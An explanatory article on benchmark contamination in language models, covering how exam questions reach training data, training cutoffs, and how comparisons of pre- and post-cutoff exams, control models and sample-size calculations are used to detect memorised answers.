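# Do language models' exam scores reflect memorised answers? How newly published exams are used to test for contamination

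## What is a contaminated test, and what does a training cutoff mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers and outside researchers measure what a model can do by giving it exams, such as mathematics contests, medical licensing papers, programming tasks and large collections of multiple-choice questions. Researchers call a standard exam a benchmark and each question in it an item. Many of these exams were public before the model existed, so the text used to train it may include the questions and perhaps the answers. A test is contaminated if the model's training data contains the test's questions or answers, or close copies of them.

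*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Nobody can tell from the scores which student had the key, and the same difficulty arises with language models. A school could try to find out, but people outside an AI company usually have no way to search a model's training text.

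### How exam questions get into the training data

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions of the next word. Post-training then uses more carefully chosen material, including example answers and feedback. With feedback, the procedure strengthens whatever led to answers that a human rater or an automatic checker marked as good. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists their training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by other models). Exam material could be in any of these sources.

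The most obvious way for test questions to enter training data is through the web. Exam boards and contest organisers post past papers, often with worked solutions. Teachers copy them onto course pages, and candidates discuss the questions on forums the same evening. The crawlers that collect web pages for training can pick up all of this. Tests that researchers build specially for AI spread in much the same way. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of a new benchmark soon turn up in repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. Sometimes the answers were public before the test was. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that its makers took from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that many AI developers train on those projects,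 which contain the original human-written fixes.

Developers filter their training data. Anthropic, for example, reports that it removes duplicates and that its crawler doesn't access password-protected pages. But *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a filter that looks for exact copies of a test question can miss paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic variants. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, reports an early case. A manual check of the overlaps between the training data and one test found 132 Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, in a different format from the one in the test.

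### Training cutoffs

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer says the training data contains little or nothing. An exam is pre-cutoff for a model if it was made public before that date, and post-cutoff if it was made public later. The same exam can therefore be post-cutoff for one model and pre-cutoff for another. For example, a contest held in March 2025 is post-cutoff for a model whose data ends in December 2024, but pre-cutoff for its successor trained a year later.

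The choice of cutoff date matters. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two for each model. The "training data cutoff" is the end of the whole range of training data, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the first is July 2025 and the second is January 2025. Such gaps probably arise partly because people keep writing about events for months after they happen, so the training data contains less about the last months before it ends.

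The later date, the training data cutoff, is the one that matters for contamination. An evaluator who went by Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliable knowledge cutoff, in January 2025, would treat an exam published that April as safe. The model might answer poorly about much that happened that spring, but the exam could easily be in its training data. A 2026 version of Anthropic's page still shows a gap for a newer model, with a reliable knowledge cutoff of August 2025 and a training data cutoff of January 2026.

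Even the later date is a soft edge. The testing project MathArena publishes a monthly set of research-level problems, ArXivMath, which it draws from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the set for June 2026, and June 2026 is also that model's stated cutoff. The company had not checked whether any of the abstracts were in the training data, and wrote that "some contamination cannot be ruled out". (A stated cutoff can also simply be wrong.)

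### Kinds of exposure

How much an earlier encounter with a test should worry anyone depends on what exactly the model met. An invented question helps here. Suppose a 2023 contest contained this item:

*A bakery sells rolls only in bags of 6 and bags of 11. What is the largest number of rolls that a customer cannot buy exactly?*

The answer is 49. No mix of bags gives 49, while every number from 50 to 55 is possible, and adding bags of 6 to those gives every higher number.

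The closest kind of exposure is to the question together with its answer. If the training data contains the bakery puzzle with "49" next to it, a model that answers 49 may have worked the puzzle out or recalled the page, and the correct answer doesn't show which. A high score on items like this is therefore compatible with skill but is weak evidence of it. The worry is about memorised answers, meaning answers that the model gives because it recalls the particular question and that it would not have reached otherwise. By this definition, a model that recalls 49 but could also have found it in a few lines of arithmetic has not given a memorised answer.

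Seeing a test question without its answer during training is a milder form of contamination than seeing both, and *DCR* (2025), a paper on measuring contamination, puts the two on separate levels. The milder form is also common. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test that covers dozens of subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced it, concedes that models may have seen the exact questions and answers, but adds that most of the questions came from PDFs or websites that kept the answers on a separate page. An answer page that reads "14. A, 15. C" is not much use to a model that cannot connect it with the right set of questions. A high score is then still mostly evidence of skill, since there is no answer to recall, unless a person or another model later wrote a solution that also ended up in the training data.

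A near-duplicate is a question that differs from an earlier one only in wording, numbers or layout. If the training data contains the same puzzle with only the wording changed, to croissants in boxes of 6 and 11, a model can recall the answer, 49, and be right. A high score after that sort of exposure is as doubtful as one after exposure to the original. If the numbers differ too, with bags of 7 and 9, the answer in the training data is 47, and a model that repeated it would get the contest question wrong. The model could still reuse the method, which is to multiply the two bag sizes and subtract both from the product. This works for any two sizes with no common factor, so a model that does it correctly has shown some skill, if a narrow one.

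Researchers define contamination differently, but some count even test items that have been translated or reworded with synonyms, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025). There is good reason to include reworded items, because training on them can raise scores without being detected. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which such training raised a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, to the level of GPT-4, while filters that look for matching runs of words missed the reworded items.

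A model may also have practised on similar questions. Its training data might contain no copy of the bakery puzzle in any form, but thousands of other puzzles about bags, boxes, coins and stamps. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compare a model that has seen 3 school-mathematics questions of one type with a model that has seen 10,000. The fourth question may still call for reasoning in several steps, while the 10,001st may need only the completion of a familiar pattern, which they liken to "muscle memory". They call this task contamination. It falls outside the definition of contamination above, because no part of the test itself was in the data, and it seems odd to hold practice against a model when every exam candidate does it. A high score after heavy practice does show skill, but it is less clear how far that skill extends, so treating the score as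 a sign of general reasoning ability may overstate what the model can do.

Contamination is harder to define for exams of knowledge, because they are meant to test recall. Nwadike and colleagues quote an MMLU item that asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", a label no human could derive without having come across it. A model that learned the term from a logic textbook has learned a fact and should be able to use it when the question comes in another form, whereas a model that learned only that this item goes with option A has memorised an answer. Medical exams contain many questions like this, so saying that a model is "just remembering" is a weak criticism in medicine unless it specifies whether the model remembers the fact or the exam item.

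### Exposure, recitation and a raised score

When people say that a model "memorised the test", they may mean that the test was in its training data, that the model can recite it, or that seeing it raised the model's score. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

A model may be unable to reproduce a test that was in its training data. Suppose a crawler collected a single copy of the bakery puzzle among trillions of words. Someone then gives the model the first half of the puzzle and asks for the rest, and the model writes a different puzzle about a bakery.

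Now suppose that hundreds of sites copied the puzzle, and the model completes it word for word and adds the answer, 49. The same model also solves the puzzle with bags of 7 and 9, 5 and 13, and 8 and 15, so it would have earned the mark without memorising the answer. Singh (2026) argues more generally in *LeakScale* that even a verbatim response does not show whether a correct answer came from ability or from prior access.

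A score can also rise without any recitation. A model that cannot reproduce a single sentence of the puzzle might still partly retain a forum thread about it, making 49 a little more likely as an answer whenever 6 and 11 appear together. That could be enough to turn a shaky calculation into a correct answer. Something similar happened with a SWE-bench Verified task whose automatic tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly require. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning on the task, mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, information that is in the software's public release notes. The model had not recited the task or its solution, but it had information that a solver with only the task description would have lacked. OpenAI offers the case as a sign of contamination in its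 own models.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. People who have the training data can search it for evidence of exposure. Recitation can be tested by prompting the model and comparing its output with the original. It is harder to show that exposure raised a score, because that requires knowing how the same model would have done without the exposure. Singh made that comparison on a small scale by giving two models the hidden answers to some newly written tasks and withholding them for others. The exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Outsiders cannot do this with a finished commercial model, because they cannot remove the 2023 contest from what it was trained on.

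### The replacement exam

Outsiders can check for memorised answers by giving the model a replacement exam, which is a post-cutoff exam of the same kind and intended difficulty as the one it may have seen. If a model scored 90% on the 2023 contest and also scores about 90% on a contest held after its cutoff, memorised answers probably contributed little to the earlier result. If it scores 60% on the later contest, they may have contributed a lot, or the new contest may have been harder, and telling these apart takes some statistics. A replacement exam doesn't remove the benefit of practice, however. A model with thousands of bag-and-box puzzles in its training data still benefits from them on the new exam.

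The result matters because people use a model's score to predict how it will do on questions that nobody has written yet. Song and colleagues note that organisations use benchmark scores in procurement, investment and governance. Angulo and colleagues say that claims about model performance already inform decisions about people such as patients, defendants, and job or loan applicants. Suppose two models scored 90% and 85% on an old licensing exam, and memorised answers supplied ten points of the 90% and none of the 85%. A hospital that chooses by score will pick the weaker model and expect too much of it. Conversely, a buyer who dismisses the 90% only because the exam was in the training data may turn down a model that would have scored 90% on any similar exam.

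## What did the first comparisons of old and new questions find?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and supported its claims about the model largely with exams written for people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results on more than thirty, from school history papers to sommelier certificates. The best known is the bar exam, which US law graduates take before they can practise. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile of human candidates. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

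Most of GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021. OpenAI tested the model on the latest publicly available official past papers, or on practice papers from 2022–2023 study books. Some of the questions could easily have been on the web before the cutoff, so OpenAI searched the training data for them.

### OpenAI's search for matching text

OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the pretraining data, leaving only letters and numbers. It then picked three random runs of 50 characters from each question and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the pretraining data. OpenAI rescored each exam without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the original and new scores.

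The search found no matches for the bar exam. It matched 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, but GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 169 when OpenAI left those questions out. Across all the exams, removing the matched questions raised the score about as often as it lowered it, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect. A few exams had few unmatched questions left to score. On a multiple-choice exam in English literature, for example, 45 of the 55 questions matched. GPT-4 got 73% on the whole exam and 60% on the ten unmatched questions.

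On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 64% of the matched questions correctly and 84% of the others. The matched questions were probably harder or of a different type, since seeing a question in training is unlikely to make GPT-4 worse at it. If so, the comparison can't show whether exposure raised the score.

OpenAI acknowledged several weaknesses in its search. It could miss a match if the wording differed slightly. It checked only for questions, so it couldn't show whether the training data also contained the answers, which would be a more serious kind of exposure. OpenAI also didn't check the post-training data, which it thought was too small to contain many exam questions.

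The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the method in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They called it "brittle" because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. It would have missed even the croissant version of the bakery puzzle, which shares no run of 50 characters with the original. They preferred methods that measure how close two questions are in meaning, though they admitted that nobody has an objective rule for how close is too close.

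Outsiders couldn't settle the matter by repeating the tests because, as *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) points out, OpenAI had not made its exam data available. The bar exam may have been the least contaminated of the exams. Narayanan and Kapoor inferred that it was freshly made, because outside collaborators had run it for OpenAI, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) notes that nobody can independently verify the claim of no contamination. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez raised a separate problem with the 90th-percentile ranking. It compared GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July, and this made GPT-4's ranking look too good, whatever was in its training data.

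### Easy problems from either side of September 2021

A better test came from Codeforces, a website that has held programming contests since 2010 and dates every problem. Soon after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He gave the model some of the site's easiest problems. GPT-4 solved all 10 from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones.

Twenty problems is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the result. If GPT-4 had been equally good at both groups, the chance of its ten successes all being among the ten older problems would be 1 in 184,756. This doesn't rule out that the newer problems were harder, or that He happened to choose unusual ones.

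Narayanan and Kapoor then looked more closely at 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before September 5 and none from after September 12. They don't say how many problems they tried, but a gradual rise in difficulty over the years would be unlikely to cause a sudden drop within a single week, at the stated cutoff. They also found that GPT-4, given only a problem's title, gave a link to the contest it came from. The model had no internet access, so it must have learned the link in training.

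None of this undermined OpenAI's published Codeforces result. The company had tested GPT-4 on recent contests, and the model's rating was 392, below the 5th percentile of human competitors.

### Problems with many copies and problems with few

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested the informal observation in a large study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. On Codeforces, the models had to write a program, and the researchers recorded its pass rate, the share of the site's test cases it passed. On Project Euler, the models had to give the final answer, usually a single number, without running any code.

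The study's main idea was to consider how widely each problem had spread as well as its date. The researchers counted how often a problem's name or number appeared in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a problem was published before the model's training cutoff, many mentions probably meant that the training data contained many copies and solutions. A model that relied on recall should therefore do better on widely copied old problems than on obscure ones of the same difficulty. The number of mentions should make no difference for problems published after the cutoff.

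They tested this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant. In simplified form, it was:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × difficulty + c × log(GitHub mentions)

Here p is the chance of passing a test case, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The values of a, b and c can differ before and after the cutoff. The researchers reported c as an odds ratio, the number the odds are multiplied by when the logarithm of the mentions goes up by one. A ratio of 1 means no association. The results are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

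| Model and site | Odds ratio before the cutoff | Odds ratio after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 (1.206 to 1.749) | no problems solved |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Project Euler | 1.277 (0.986 to 1.567) | no problems solved |

The Codeforces figures are based on 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. GPT-4's results fit the pattern that recall would produce, and the two intervals don't overlap. The effect is modest, though. If the logarithm is natural and one problem has a pass rate of 50%, a problem with a hundred times as many mentions would have a pass rate of about 55%.

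The evidence for GPT-3.5 Turbo is weaker because its intervals overlap. In a conference talk on the study, Roberts and colleagues concluded that Codeforces had contaminated GPT-4 and drew no conclusion about GPT-3.5 Turbo. The final version of the paper, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, adds Google's model Code Bison, which showed a similar association before its assumed cutoff of February 2023. There were too few later problems to say much about the period after it.

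Neither model solved any of the 72 Project Euler problems published after the cutoff, so there was nothing to compare after that date. The models' successes on the 765 earlier problems are suspicious in themselves, because these puzzles are hard to answer without running a program. The researchers said in their talk that they were fairly sure of memorisation because the models had got any of them right at all.

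### Why this is stronger evidence than a drop

Even if newer problems are harder, that alone would not explain why the number of copies mattered only for problems from before September 2021. After that cutoff, GPT-4 did no better on widely copied problems than on others. It should have done better if programmers were copying classic problems with well-known methods, which a model could solve easily without having seen them.

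Other explanations are harder to dismiss. The researchers counted the Codeforces mentions in July 2023, when a problem from 2015 had had eight years to accumulate them and one from that spring only a few months. The counts may therefore identify classics less reliably among new problems, which could hide a real association.

The problems might also have changed in other ways. Roberts and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the mix of topics and difficulty levels after the cutoff, but the typical test input in the published examples grew from 18 characters to 38. The link between difficulty and pass rate also weakened after the cutoff, and they could not fully explain why. In the talk they acknowledged that the Codeforces problems had shifted in many ways over time and that these shifts were hard to separate, but they argued that the effect for GPT-4 was large enough for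 the conclusion to hold. They also acknowledged that some unmeasured factor might affect both a model's exposure to a problem and its performance on it.

One of the study's checks for recall did not support contamination. The models were given a problem's number and asked for its title, and the number of GitHub mentions made no difference to how well they did. This is only weak evidence against contamination, since a model can retain something useful about a solution without being able to recite the title. The study makes a good case that GPT-4 had seen old Codeforces problems and that this helped it, but it does not show how many of GPT-4's correct answers were memorised.

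### Datasets from before and after the training data

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, applied the same idea to whole datasets. Researchers were then impressed that language models could do a task from just an instruction or a few examples in the prompt. Li and Flanigan suspected task contamination, meaning that the models might already have been trained on examples of the same tasks.

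They ran 12 models on 16 datasets of classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They compared each model's score with a baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. If 60% of the reviews are positive, for example, a model has to score above 60% to show any skill. Of the 192 combinations of model and dataset, 136 used a dataset released before the model's training data was collected, and 56 used one released afterwards. The models were significantly more likely to beat the baseline on the earlier datasets.

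To check whether the later tasks were harder, Li and Flanigan looked at the scores of models that other researchers had trained specially for each task. Those scores had almost no relation to the year of release (R² = 0.001, on a scale from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one). Li and Flanigan had also removed some tasks known to be difficult for language models. Together these steps were a reasonable early form of difficulty adjustment, although a later task can be as hard as an earlier one for specially trained models and still be harder for a general model.

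In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the training data and the model could not be prompted to produce examples of the task. The model beat the yardstick by a statistically significant margin in only one of them. This may partly reflect how weak many of the models were. The older a model's training data, the more datasets are newer than it, so the four models with the oldest data, all weak by the standards of 2023, supply half of the 56 combinations with a newer dataset. However, Li and Flanigan found the same gap when they compared earlier and later datasets model by model, which a difference in strength between models can't explain.

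Another result supports the same conclusion. Average performance rose between two successive versions of GPT-3 on datasets from before 2021 but fell on later ones. A general improvement in ability should have raised performance on both.

The study also found a case where the release date was misleading. Some GPT-3 models did surprisingly well on FOMC, a dataset of monetary policy statements released after their training data ended. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used the data from those tests to update its models. They describe date comparisons as having "high recall, but low precision", meaning that the method will probably catch contamination that raises scores but will also give false alarms when something else has changed over time.

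### Scores month by month

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test designed to stay usable as new models come out. It has 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all from the programming sites LeetCode and AtCoder, each labelled with its date. Evaluators can score a model on only the problems published after its training cutoff, or plot its scores by month and look for a sudden change.

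Several models did worse on newer problems. A 33-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but close to none of those from September, when DeepSeek released it. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped on LeetCode problems from November 2023, its stated cutoff, onwards. Codestral, a programming model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

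The test contains only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so a single month's score is noisy, and Codestral's drop of 8.2 points is much weaker evidence of contamination than DeepSeek's far larger one. But Jain and colleagues could compare these scores with other models' scores from the same months, and GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no sharp drop. If the LeetCode problems had become much harder in September, those models' scores should have fallen sharply too. The models that fell on LeetCode also stayed fairly steady on AtCoder, so they were not generally worse at new problems. The most likely explanation is that their training data included LeetCode problems with solutions. The DeepSeek model with the large drop had only been pretrained, which suggests that the problems entered its training data at that stage. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed higher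 scores on the July and August contests and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

A steady score is harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff was April 2023, before the earliest problem in the set, so there was no reason to expect its score to change. The Claude 3 models had a cutoff of August 2023, later than some of the problems. Their steady scores suggest that those problems either were not in their training data or did little to raise their scores.

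### What outlasted the models

All of these models are now obsolete, and their scores are very weak evidence about current ones. GPT-4's Codeforces rating was 392 in March 2023. OpenAI's o3 had reached 2727 by December 2024, according to *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* (raoxj, 2024), a post on the site's forum. A model with that rating can solve easy problems without recalling their solutions.

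The method has held up better. Outsiders with no access to the training data found strong signs of contamination using only dated questions and a model's stated training cutoff. The persuasive results also compared the drop in scores with other evidence, such as the number of copies of each problem or other models' scores in the same months. Programming was unusually easy to test this way, because contest sites publish new problems all year and a computer can mark the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to divide GPT-4's other exams by date, so for law or medicine an evaluator would need a new exam and a way to tell whether it was as hard as the old one.

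## How does a replacement exam test for contamination?

Programming sites publish dated problems all year, but a licensing exam or school contest usually appears once or twice a year, as a single paper that may be harder or easier than the last. To use such an exam, an evaluator compares the model's scores on two editions, one from either side of its training cutoff:

1. Choose an exam that recurs in the same format, and take a pre-cutoff and a post-cutoff edition.
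2. Establish the dates. For the model, use the end of all its training data. For the exam, use the day when candidates first saw the questions.
3. Switch off web search and any other tool that could fetch the paper or its answer key.
4. Give both editions to the same version of the model, with the same instructions, reasoning budget, number of attempts and marking.
5. Adjust for any difference in difficulty.
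6. Subtract the post-cutoff score from the pre-cutoff score to get the post-cutoff drop.
7. Work out how much of the drop chance could explain, and report that range with it.

The old and new questions need to come from a recurring exam, because other differences between them can hide the effect of memorisation. In *LongSocialBench*, Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about long online discussions. To check for contamination, they compared discussions from 2008 to 2018 on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, with some from early 2026 on Hacker News, a technology forum. Eighteen models averaged 43.6% on the old material and 44.9% on the new. But Hacker News threads have long chains of replies, while Stack Exchange pages have many separate answers with short chains, and Liu and colleagues didn't correct for this difference. If the older discussions were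 harder to follow, memorisation could have raised the score on them to about the level of the newer ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't rule out contamination.

Even a suitable exam may be published only shortly after a model's cutoff. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* compares four models on the 2019 and 2025 editions of Japan's national medical exam. The latest of the four cutoffs, Claude Opus 4.1's, was in March 2025, and the health ministry released the official 2025 questions and answers on April 28. The margin is about a month, or less if candidates described the questions online after sitting the exam.

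### Adjusting for difficulty with candidates' results

If people sat both editions of an exam, evaluators can use their scores to judge which edition was harder. One method uses quantiles, comparing the model's rank among the human candidates instead of its raw score. Suppose a model scores 80% on the 2023 edition of a contest, beating 90% of the candidates, and 65% on the 2025 edition. If 65% also beats 90% of the candidates in 2025, the 2025 edition was harder and the adjusted drop is zero. If it beats only 75% of them, the evaluator looks up the score that beat 75% of candidates in 2023. If that score was 70%, the adjusted drop is 10 points, compared with a raw drop of 15.

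MathArena compares models' scores with human quantiles in mathematics contests. The candidates sit each edition while it is new, so their results are a fair basis for comparing editions, provided that the candidates are about equally able in both years. A February bar exam would be a poor match for a July one because it has many repeat candidates. Ranks also can't show a difference between two exams if the model beats every candidate on both.

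Some exam boards and preparatory schools publish the share of candidates who answered each question correctly, so an evaluator can compare a model's scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty. The Japanese study calls a question easy if at least 90% of medical students got it right, moderate if 70–89% did, and difficult if fewer than 70% did. Suppose a model scores 98%, 90% and 70% on these three groups in both exams. If the old exam is 50% easy, 30% moderate and 20% difficult, the model scores 90% overall. If the new one is 40% easy, 30% moderate and 30% difficult, it scores about 87%, a drop of about three points even though it did equally well on each group. Giving the groups the same weights in both exams removes the drop.

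Both methods assume that models and people find the same things hard, which is only partly true. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared students' results with those of 13 models, question by question. The correlation between how hard questions were for students and for models was 0.32 on one exam and 0.33 on the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of the 93 questions on the first exam that at least two leading models got wrong, only 12 were among the hardest for students. Two exams that are equally hard for people may therefore not be equally hard for a model.

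### Adjusting for difficulty with control models

Other models can serve as the yardstick instead. A control model is one for which both editions fall on the same side of the cutoff, so that it had a chance to see both of them or neither. If the new edition is harder, the control model's score should fall too, and the evaluator subtracts that fall:

adjusted drop = (tested model's old score − its new score) − (control model's old score − its new score)

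If the tested model falls from 90% to 78% and the control model from 84% to 77%, the adjusted drop (the difference of differences) is 12 − 7 = 5 percentage points.

The correction for difficulty can be large. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares original questions with reworded ones. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the models used as clean controls scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version because rewording had made the questions harder. Without a control, that gap would have looked like severe contamination.

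Good control models are hard to find. The safest control is a model too old to have seen either edition, but such a model is often much weaker than the model under test. A newer model, whose training data could include both editions, is likely to be closer in ability, and Cirkel and colleagues used some of these for the German exams. But it may have memorised more answers from the older edition, which has had longer to spread. Its score would then also drop on the newer edition, and subtracting that drop would make the evaluator underestimate contamination in the model under test.

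Xiao and Cheng ran into the shortage of clean models when they tried to group models by date. In a set of results for 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be clean. A larger set of 69 models had only a handful of clean ones, all old and weak. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, exposure then appeared to help or hurt depending on how they weighted the items. They got a stable estimate only when they chose a benchmark released midway through the range of training cutoffs, so that exposed and clean models overlapped in ability.

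The control model should be similar in ability to the model being tested, because a harder exam doesn't lower every model's score by the same number of points. Suppose a control model falls from 60% to 50%. Its odds of a correct answer have fallen by a third, from 1.5 to 1. If the odds of a model that scored 95% also fall by a third, its score drops only to about 93%. An evaluator who subtracted the control model's ten-point drop from 95% would subtract far too much.

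In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) deal with this by using many reference models. They rank 20 models on each of two tests and match scores that have the same rank, much as one would with human candidates. A smooth curve through the matched scores then predicts what an uncontaminated model with a given score on the new test would get on the old one. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test, which corresponds to 37% on the old one. It actually scores 72%, so the estimated effect of contamination is 35 points. They also repeat the calculation with random resamples of the models and questions to show how much the result depends on which ones they used. Some reference models may themselves be contaminated, but this makes the method more likely to miss contamination than to raise a false alarm.

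A test can also compare two models from the same developer, as *Test of Time* (2025) does for four developers. One of its pairs is DeepSeek-R1, with a cutoff of October 2023, and an updated version with a cutoff of July 2024. Questions from the months in between came out after the older model's cutoff but before the newer one's. If a drop in scores is due to memorised answers, it should come about nine months later in the newer model.

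The comparison is harder to interpret with a single dataset. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* uses antibody data published in 2022 to compare a version of GPT-4 with a September 2021 cutoff and two later versions with a December 2023 cutoff. The later versions did not do consistently better, and the researchers concluded that contamination was unlikely to have influenced their results. But the versions may have differed in more than their training data, and if other changes made the later versions worse at the task, they could have hidden a benefit from exposure.

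Researchers who train their own models can control the dates of the training text. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) uses a series of models trained on text up to successive dates, and measures the probability each model assigns to the correct answers on several benchmarks. If copies of a benchmark had leaked into the training text, this probability should have risen in models trained on text from after the benchmark's release, but it did not.

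### How large a drop to expect

A simple model shows how the drop depends on ability. Suppose a language model would score p on an exam unaided, and that it can recall the correct answers to a share c of the items. It gets all of those right, and a share p of the others:

score on the old exam = c + (1 − c)p = p + c(1 − p)

On a new exam of equal difficulty it has nothing to recall and scores p. The post-cutoff drop is therefore:

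drop = c(1 − p)

The drop in score is the share of items that the model gets right only because it recalls the answer. An item that the model recalls but could also have solved adds nothing to the drop.

If a model can recall the answers to half of the old exam and can answer 60% of the questions on either exam without recall, it scores 80% on the old exam and 60% on the new one, a drop of 20 points. If it can recall the same half but can answer 98% without recall, it scores 99% and 98%, a drop of only 1 point.

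So the test can hardly detect memorisation in a model that is close to full marks, but memorisation can hardly have raised that model's score either. A model that would score 98% without memorisation could gain only 2 points by recalling every answer. A high score on the new exam can show that the model would do this well without memorisation, if the new exam is as hard as the old one. A high score on the old exam can't show this, because it may include memorised answers.

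The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The model always gives the correct answer when it can recall it. If recall works only half the time, the drop halves.
- The items it can recall are no easier or harder for it than the rest. Widely copied questions may be classics that it could solve anyway, in which case the drop is smaller. If they are mostly questions that it would have got wrong, the drop is larger.
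- The two exams are equally difficult, and the model has seen none of the new one.
- Practice on similar questions helps equally with both exams.

An evaluator can also rearrange the formula to estimate c by dividing the drop by 1 − p. A fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. A fall from 99% to 98% also gives 0.5, but one more mistake on a 100-question old exam would reduce that estimate to zero.

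### How many questions it takes

A model can do worse on a new exam simply because the exam happens to include more questions that it can't answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty that this causes. He treats the questions on an exam as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model scores p₁ on an exam with n₁ items and p₂ on another with n₂ items, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

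standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed drop. Suppose a model gets 27 out of 30 (90%) on an old contest and 24 out of 30 (80%) on a new one. The standard error is about 9 points, so the interval is the 10-point drop plus or minus 18, which ranges from a rise of 8 points to a drop of 28. The three extra mistakes are therefore compatible with either no memorisation or a great deal of it.

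An evaluator can work out in advance how many items a test needs. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, uses the standard formula for two proportions. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (80% power), it is:

items per exam = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 95% to 90%, this gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or roughly 430 items on each exam. The table applies the formula to models that can recall half of the old exam.

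| Unaided score | Score on the old exam | Drop | Items needed per exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 20 points | about 80 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 points | about 200 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | about 430 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point | about 2,300 |

With 30 items on each exam, an evaluator would have about a one in five chance of detecting the 10-point drop in the second row.

It is tempting to make up for a short exam by asking the model each question many times. This removes only part of the uncertainty. Miller separates the luck in which questions the exam contains from the luck in how the model answers them. With n questions and K answers to each, the uncertainty, measured as a variance, is:

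variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance between answers / K) / n

More answers per question reduce only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. For two such exams of 30 items, one answer per question gives an interval of about ±25 points. Ten answers per question reduce it to about ±16, and no number of answers can bring it below about ±15. If a model always gets the same 27 questions right and the same 3 wrong, repetition doesn't help at all. Asking ten times shows more precisely how the model does on those 30 questions, but the evaluator needs to know whether another 30 would have been harder.

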